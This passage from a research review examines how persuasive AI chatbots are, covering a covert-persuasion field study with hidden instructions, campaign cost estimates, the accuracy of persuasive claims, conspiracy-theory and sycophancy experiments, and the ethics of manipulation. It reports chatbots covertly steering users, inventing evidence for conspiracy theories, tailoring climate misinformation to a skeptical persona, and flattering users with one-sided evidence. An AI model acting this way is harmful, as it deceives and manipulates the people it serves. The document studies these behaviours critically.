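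Getting existing supporters to vote is a more plausible use of a chatbot than converting opponents, since the petition experiments mainly moved people who already agreed. A chatbot could talk with supporters on polling day, leaving less time for the effect to fade, or help them plan when to vote. But voting takes more effort than signing an online form, and even the effect on clicking was small and fragile, so there is reason to expect a smaller effect on voting.

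The same caution applies to large or regular donations, vaccination and changes in diet. The Save the Children participants gave at most £1, out of money they had just received for taking part. Asking them for £10 a month from their own bank accounts would be a much harder test. But petition signers agreed to receive emails, so even a small action can give an organisation more chances to ask for a larger one.

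## Would chatbots persuade as much in everyday use?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. The results show how much such a conversation changes minds, but it may not take place in everyday life, because people can ignore an invitation to chat and many regular chatbot users rarely mention politics. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in the *Levers* paper that they don't know to what extent people would voluntarily hold long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

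A simple formula combines the chance of a conversation with its effect:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect per person who engages.

A weak message can win more supporters than a strong one if it reaches many more people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign invites a million people to chat, 1% accept, and the conversation raises the share of them who support the campaign by 10 percentage points. The campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1,000 supporters. If all million people instead watch an advertisement that raises support by 0.2 percentage points, the campaign gains 2,000.

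### Eight weeks of covert arguments

The experiment closest to everyday use is by Velez and colleagues, who built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though participants were paid.

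After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else had a control conversation about autumn.

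The covert chatbot could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The researchers chose UBI partly because such openings are common and partly because they expected few people to have firm views on it. They also paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

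Even so, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group after five weeks, though the researchers had expected it to reach nearly everyone. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, and by the end 60% of the group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, that would have taken 11 more weeks.

The mentions were also unevenly spread. The covert group averaged about 2.2 conversations per person in which UBI came up. If every participant had been equally likely to have such conversations, about 1 − e^(−2.2) = 89% would have had at least one. Mentions were evidently concentrated among people who often asked about work and money.

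| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude towards UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month (pp, yes/no) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.069 SD, and the interval for the yes/no measure is −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

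Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would notice. People in the covert group already rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it just as much and did not use it significantly less during the study, perhaps because the researchers were paying them to use it.

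Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, also thinks AI is unlikely to shift election results much in the near future. The field experiment fits that view, but Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Velez and colleagues stress how rarely persuasive conversations arise, but this explains only part of the tenfold gap between the two effects. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no influence on anyone else, the effect on those who heard the argument was about

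0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

The open conversation was still about five times as persuasive. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of five must come from differences in what people heard and when they heard it.

The covert arguments were much shorter and came up while people were trying to do something else. Timing probably matters too. Participants answered the UBI questions right after the open conversation, whereas weeks could have passed since the last covert mention. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, nearly three times the overall figure. The study didn't assign people to have recent openings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

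The covert effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If it had faded as fast as the effects in the *Levers* experiments, around 0.14 SD would have remained after a month, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten times.

The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views do not seem to have moved any further. However, the overall effect was only 0.034 SD, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

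A pilot on the same platform produced a larger effect. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. A hidden instruction can therefore have a noticeable effect when the conversation is about its subject.

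The main experiment hardly tested people who bring their own political questions to a chatbot. It covered only one issue, on which the researchers thought attitudes should be easy to move, so they would expect even smaller covert effects on a polarized issue. The effect may also have been smaller because participants knew they might see persuasive material and the researchers had not trained the models to persuade.

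### What people ask about

Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that about half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them in October 2026 for information about that year's midterm elections. Of that 8%, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

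Political use looks rarer in records of conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics had a similar share in April and May, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

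The surveys and the records are compatible because the surveys count people and the records count conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about the election once and about recipes a hundred times is counted in a survey as a political user, but only about 1% of their conversations are political. The survey figures imply that 0.08 × 0.40 ≈ 3% of American adults, or roughly eight million people, wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to choose a candidate, even though such requests are a tiny share of what people type.

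Politics in a broader sense is also much more common than elections. Conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues made up about 5.75% of the Claude total. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have

80 × 0.0575 ≈ 4.6

of these over eight weeks, if they were typical. Most people probably have fewer, since the UBI mentions suggest that such topics cluster among certain users. Much of this use is also practical. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing account for 89.5% of what users typed about politics, which includes matters such as taxes and state services.

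People may prefer to get political information elsewhere. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, 56% never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable using one to help choose a candidate. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found in August 2025 that 75% of Americans never got news from one.

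Elections increase political use of chatbots. Eight states in the Free Systems data held primaries in May 2026, and the share of conversations there that were political rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later.

Many more Americans ask chatbots about health than about elections. A quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, according to Pew Research Center (2026), about three times the share who asked about the midterms. Similar shares use them to understand a doctor's diagnosis or a lab result, and nearly all of these users find the information at least somewhat helpful. Most of these questions are uncontroversial, but a parent who already asks a chatbot about a rash may well ask it about a vaccine.

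### When people want an answer

Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise a political subject themselves are harder to persuade, because people who talk about politics tend to be the most engaged and have the firmest views. That is plausible for a subject such as abortion. But people also ask when they don't know enough to have a view, and then they have little existing opinion to overcome. The New Republic describes a Californian whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude, asked which of them fitted his values, and narrowed the field to two.

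Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment suggesting that neutral information can affect voters' choices. During the 2024 election cycle, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data or whatever source they normally preferred. Those with the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and their preferred candidates matched their policy views more closely.

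Closer matches mean a chatbot can affect votes without arguing for a side or changing anyone's opinion of a policy, and experiments that measure only policy attitudes would miss this. But the Stanford researchers recruited the users, so their result doesn't show how many people would seek out such a guide.

Other studies of information-seeking have the same limitation. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or the ordinary digital voter guide to answer questions about the November 2024 ballot measures. In *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), 937 people had to complete at least five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o on an assigned topic to be paid. The people who talked with GPT-3 raised the subject themselves, but they were also paid to take part.

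A better test would use people's own questions. Researchers could recruit regular users of a chatbot, wait until they ask about a contested subject, and randomly vary whether the answer is neutral or leans to one side. Many users would have to take part for enough of them to ask about any one subject.

### What a campaign would pay

Chen and colleagues, the political scientists who tested Claude on immigrant tuition, tried to estimate what it would cost a campaign to persuade people with a chatbot. They started from an experiment with 5,198 people in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive. Five weeks later, each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points on the yes/no measure.

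To find out how many people would choose to talk with a chatbot, researchers bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Although the second campaign offered people $1 to chat, only 102 of the 8,253 users it reached wrote at least one message, and only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

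The researchers calculated the cost of persuading one person by dividing the cost of each contact by its expected effect. They assumed that a chatbot conversation would have the full 5 pp effect outside the experiment. For advertising, they asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. They used the lowest answer, 1%. The table adds the result for the median answer, 14%.

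| Method | Cost of one contact | Assumed effect (pp, yes/no) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

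Chen and colleagues report that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per person and ordinary campaigning costs $100, but this comparison depends heavily on their assumptions. Under the median expert's estimate, advertising is several times cheaper than any chatbot method. The chatbot figures are also probably too low. The researchers noticed that people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than the paid participants on Prolific. One of the figures, $53, also counts people who typed one message and left. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two messages raises it to $73.

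Reaching enough people is another obstacle. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would gain 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 votes if the response rate stayed the same. Chen and colleagues think it might fall, because their advertisements came from a university, which people tend to trust more than other senders.

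### How voters see AI outreach

A campaign could also lose goodwill by using a chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of a campaign contacting voters about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether voters would talk with a human or an AI chatbot.

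In both countries, people judged AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought less of the organization behind it. Outreach that aimed to persuade was received worse than outreach that aimed to inform, in similar ways. This might give campaigns another reason to use the information prompt, but only if voters see the conversation as informative, and an honest campaign would have to admit that it also hopes to persuade them.

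The effect on participation is less clear. Willingness to take part was the only one of the six outcomes on which AI had no consistent disadvantage. People may dislike the practice without refusing a particular conversation, or the question may have been too hypothetical to reveal a difference, since no campaign contacted anyone in the experiment.

Once people start talking to a chatbot, the AI label seems to matter as little as it did for conspiracy beliefs. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that admitted to being AI were as persuasive as ones that claimed to be human, even five weeks later. So the distaste that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found could reduce the number of conversations, or damage the campaign's reputation, without making each conversation less effective.

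### Would a more capable chatbot reach more people?

Chen and colleagues' comparisons with campaign advertisements suggest that greater capability can make a conversation more persuasive, but this is of limited help to a campaign that has to recruit its audience. If a newer model doubled the five-week effect to 10 percentage points, the cost per person persuaded in the second Meta campaign would fall from $53 to $26, which is still well above $7. Cheaper computing would save almost nothing, because running the model cost about 5 cents of the $2.64 per conversation and the rest was spent on getting people to talk. Raising the share who respond from 0.9% to 5% would multiply the number of people persuaded by more than five, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a more capable model would do that by itself.

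Capability could ease the limit more for chatbots that people already use. A more useful assistant attracts more users, who bring it more of their questions. It may also be better at working an argument into a conversation. In the UBI experiment, an automatic classifier found about 18 openings per participant, but the chatbot mentioned UBI in only 11% of those conversations. Some of the openings were probably too slight to use, but a more skilful model might raise UBI naturally in many of the others.

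It is unclear whether users would put up with this. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from the covert conversations and had the model write new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. A reward model that predicts what users prefer scored the new replies 0.41 SD lower than the covert ones. A model that writes better might narrow that gap, but a company would still be asking users to accept arguments they hadn't requested.

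Trust might also build up over months of use, and four weeks is a short time to come to rely on an assistant. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among participants who trusted the platform and 0.021 SD among those who did not, though this difference could be due to chance.

The growth in chatbot use since GPT-3 may matter more than the growth in persuasiveness. The rough estimates based on training compute and on human persuaders suggest newer chatbots have about twice GPT-3's effect per conversation. Few people had tried talking with a chatbot when GPT-3 came out, and half of American adults now do.

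## Does persuasion by chatbots leave people better informed?

When a chatbot changes someone's mind, it may have corrected a mistake or caused one, and the size of the change doesn't show which. To check whether people ended up closer to the truth, researchers need questions with known answers.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a chatbot always moves people by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards the side it argues for, and it argues for the truth in a share *t* of its conversations. On average, beliefs move towards the truth by

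10*t* − 10(1 − *t*) = 10(2*t* − 1) points.

If a chatbot moves people 10 points toward whichever side it argues for, and it argues for the truth 90% of the time, people end up 8 points closer to the truth on average. If it argues for the truth only half the time, they end up no closer on average, even though the chatbot is just as persuasive.

When a question depends partly on values, researchers can test whether people know more of the relevant facts after a conversation, or check whether the chatbot's claims were accurate. A 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. That is some reason for optimism about ordinary use, though a chatbot instructed to win an argument may do worse.

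### How accurate are a persuasive chatbot's claims?

The largest check of chatbots' claims comes from the *Levers* experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a subset of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across all the claims, the average rating was 77, and 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

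However, the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (pp, 0 to 100 scale) | Share of claims that were accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (GPT-4o, March 2025 version) |
| March 2025 instead of August 2024 version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
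| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

In the most persuasive conditions, the chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions and 0.9 across all conditions.

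| Conditions | Accurate claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive | 15.5 | 6.6 |

The most persuasive chatbots gave people about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. Whether that leaves someone better informed depends on how much harm a false claim does and what they would have heard otherwise. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading. They warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to work out what matters most.

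Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which came out more than two years before GPT-4.5. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate, so scale seems to help, but a company's own post-training can cancel the benefit.

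### Do false claims make a chatbot more persuasive?

These results might suggest that chatbots persuade people by lying. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which would hardly change people's attitudes even if lies were very persuasive.

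Comparing all the conditions in the *Levers* experiments gives better evidence. Once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, chatbots that made a greater number of inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to keep producing claims for one side may run out of accurate ones and start using doubtful or invented ones.

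The false claims may still have had some influence. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. If false claims work about as well as true ones, a persuader gains nothing by replacing a true claim with a false one, but a persuader who has run out of true claims still gains by adding false ones.

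It is unclear whether the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy persists in the models of 2026. In the expert study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. But every model was given the information prompt, so the study can't show whether that prompt still lowers accuracy.

### Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Participants in the expert study were barely more suspicious of partners who made a larger share of inaccurate claims, so distrust could do little to protect them from false information. Their ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, which means that this share explained about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Participants who heard more inaccurate claims also felt that they had learned more, as did those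 who heard more accurate ones, so feeling that you have learned something is poor evidence that you are better informed.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested people's accuracy directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave students difficult questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer and was right about half the time.

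In the first experiment, with 123 students, the chatbot won this last argument 79% of the time. The students had been very unsure of their answers, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The chatbot succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% of the time when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Since 51% of the students had been right at first, the share who were right afterwards should have been about

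0.51 × 0.18 + 0.49 × 0.76 ≈ 46%.

The actual share was 47%. Nearly four in five students had changed their answer, but as a group they knew no more than before.

These students learned the correct answer after each conversation, which helped them judge the chatbot. 95% of them followed a chatbot that had been right four times in a row, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times. In experiments without feedback, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. Voters rarely get such feedback on political questions, and even when they see a policy's results, they often can't tell whether the policy caused them.

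### Arguing for conspiracy theories

One hopeful view is that truth has an advantage in argument because true claims have more and better evidence. Costello and colleagues tested this in a 2026 series of experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which chatbots argued for and against conspiracy theories. Participants each named a theory they were unsure about, and their average belief in it was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

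The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In the third experiment, they also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
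|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The experiments had no control conversation, so drift could have slightly affected each figure. But each person heard a randomly assigned side, so the gap between the two groups, 25.7 points in the first experiment, must come from the chatbot.

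On average, truth had no clear advantage when GPT-4o was free to lie. Other experiments had similar results. Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their own answers. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared chatbots with paid human persuaders. The chatbots outperformed the humans more consistently when both steered people towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

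Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory mostly made people think it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it led some people to abandon it.

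Corrections also worked. When another conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This test favoured the correction because it came last, right after the researchers told participants that the first chatbot had misled them. Outside an experiment, people might never hear a correction.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, an increase that could be due to chance.

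Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its effect in favour of conspiracy theories by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left its effect against them largely intact. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the model's refusals. In 14.8% of the conversations, it did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. But when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. That would be about 7.6 points, so weaker arguments account for more than half of the drop.

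Even with this instruction, belief in the theories rose. A model can mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. A fact-checker who examines each claim separately may find nothing to correct.

The newer models provide more evidence that lying isn't what makes a chatbot persuasive. The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A very capable model can therefore favour true claims over false ones, but its developer has to build it to do so.

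### Do newer chatbots agree with people to keep them?

In the journal version of the GPT-3 study, *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3’s communication with diverse social groups*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) asked whether newer models would persuade people with accurate facts or side with them to keep them as users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or other harm. In the paper's 2025 preprint, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right than people who used a less agreeable one.

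Sycophancy can also affect political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation made the chats more enjoyable.

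*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows why one-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a hidden rule allows any three even numbers. A player who sees 2-4-6 guesses that the numbers must be even and go up by 2, and a sycophantic chatbot offers another example that fits the guess, such as 8-10-12.

If only one in ten of the permitted sequences goes up by 2, this example would be ten times as likely under the player's guess as under the true rule. A player who thought the two rules equally likely should now be 91% sure of the guess, and 99% sure after another such example. This reasoning is sound if the examples are a fair sample, but a fair sample would soon include a sequence like 2-8-14, which disproves the guess. A sycophantic chatbot never shows such a sequence, so the player becomes more certain without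 getting closer to the truth.

In an experiment with 557 people, Batista and Griffiths had GPT-5.1 run this game. When it showed random even numbers, 29.5% of the players found the rule. When it chose examples in its default way, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of players whose chatbots were told to be sycophantic. When it was told to praise the players but not told how to choose examples, 11.8% found the rule. As in the political experiments, the one-sided evidence seems to have mattered more than the flattery.

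In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found more reassuring results across 30 kinds of decision, such as investing, giving money away and judging public policies. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning, then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after talking to a standard chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected these people to move further apart. On questions with correct answers, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

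A biased chatbot can still inform people. If it gives 1.63 supporting arguments for every opposing one, 38% of its arguments (1 / 2.63) oppose the person's view, which may be more than they would have thought of alone. In the number game, however, a player whose chatbot offered only matching examples had no way to discover the mistake.

The political results also conflict less than they appear to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, and some effects only when they told the chatbots to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot likewise brought people together less than the standard one did, though it didn't drive them apart.

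There is little sign that competition for users is making chatbots more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Their participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer agreement to being challenged, but people may not want more agreement than they already get.

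### Climate answers for a skeptical user

An average across models can hide large differences between them. For *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), the campaign group Global Witness posed as two imaginary users and asked Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI the same seven questions as each, during the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. One user said they trusted institutions and liked scientists, while the other said they disliked scientists, trusted online influencers and thought COVID-19 was not real. Neither gave an opinion on climate change.

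Meta AI gave both users similar information. ChatGPT told the conspiratorial user that there is a scientific consensus on human-caused climate change. It also suggested some climate skeptics to follow, but warned that scientists dispute many of their claims.

Grok changed its answers the most. It gave the conventional user reasonable information and recommended climate scientists. It told the conspiratorial user that the climate crisis was uncertain and recommended well-known climate misinformers as "truth-tellers". It also claimed that the United Nations had forecast a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030 because of net zero policies, but Global Witness could not find this forecast.

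This test was small, used strongly worded introductions, and measured chatbots' answers rather than anyone's beliefs. But it suggests that how a climate conversation affects a skeptic may now depend on the chatbot. GPT-3's replies tended to follow the scientific consensus, but a skeptic who asked Grok about climate change in late 2025 might have become more skeptical.

### Will everyone end up with the same opinions?

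If a few models advise most of the population, they could also move many people towards the same view. That would be dangerous if the models were wrong, because people's errors would no longer cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people estimate something, and their individual errors have an SD of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the group's average will typically be off by 10 / √1,000 ≈ 0.3 points. If a tenth of the variance in their errors comes from advice they all received, it will be off by about

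√(0.1 × 10²) ≈ 3.2 points,

and asking more people will hardly help.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are some evidence for this risk, since their chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Learning the correct answers can't fully explain this, because the gap narrowed about as much for decisions that depend on personal preferences. In the GPT-3 study, participants' writing also moved closer to the model's stance as the conversations went on. ChatGPT alone now has a billion weekly users, so even a small shared influence could matter.

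The companies that build the models could also use this influence deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the expert study that these companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's resistance to conspiracy theories shows that a model can favour one side even when its user asks for the other. GPT-5.2 favoured the truth, but a company could also make a model favour one side on a question of values.

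However, two groups can move closer together without everyone adopting the same opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap right after one conversation, and persuasive effects on policy attitudes usually shrink over the following months. The climate test also showed differences between companies' models, so their users could end up with different views.

Sycophancy also works against uniformity, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone can't move them all to the same view. Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot only confirms what each user already thinks, the average beliefs of a large group stay the same while individuals become more certain. Researchers could look for both effects by following users of different companies' chatbots for several years and checking whether people who use the same one become more alike in their views or just more certain of them.

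## When is AI persuasion at scale wrong, and what restrains it?

A conversation with a chatbot can wrong someone even if it leaves them better informed, for instance if the chatbot's purpose was hidden from them. Whether persuasion is wrong therefore depends partly on how it works and who is behind it, not only on whether people end up closer to the truth.

### Rational persuasion, manipulation and deception

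Philosophers usually treat rational persuasion, which changes minds by giving reasons, as the acceptable way to influence people. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, set out four conditions that are together enough for it:

1. The persuader brings the listener to adopt an attitude.
2. The persuader does this only by giving the listener reasons for it.
3. The listener adopts the attitude because they recognise those reasons.
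4. The persuader intends all of this.

A reason, in this sense, is a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude. A false claim is not a reason, however convincing it sounds, and neither is a threat or a bribe. The persuader doesn't have to be neutral. A climate expert who wants to convince a skeptic is still persuading rationally if she lays out the evidence on both sides because she trusts it to be convincing.

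The fourth condition is hard to apply to chatbots because philosophers disagree about whether software can intend anything. Mitchell and Douglas consider the intent of the person or organisation behind a message. A campaign that tells a chatbot to argue for its policy clearly intends to persuade. Nobody gave GPT-3 such an instruction in the climate and Black Lives Matter (BLM) study, so even if it changed minds, that may not count as persuasion.

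Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three families. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden. For example, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Others see manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or some other mistake. A third group sees it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging.

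Each family misses something. A guilt trip is manipulative even when the victim can see what is happening, so manipulation can't consist only of hidden influence. Not every appeal to emotion is manipulative, either. Asking people how they would feel if someone treated them the same way is an ordinary part of moral argument, and the role-play that raised support for refugees worked in a similar way. The chatbots that led people through a series of growing commitments until they signed a petition came closer to pressure.

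Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people further from the belief they would endorse after seeing all the relevant information available and having enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move their choices further from those they would endorse under the same conditions. Philosophers traditionally hold that deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, but Tarsney drops this requirement because a misleading chatbot is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

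Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that climate change made a recent flood worse, and would settle on 50% after looking into it properly. A chatbot that moves her to 40% has not deceived her, but one that moves her to 90% has, because it leaves her 40 points from her considered view when she started only 30 points away.

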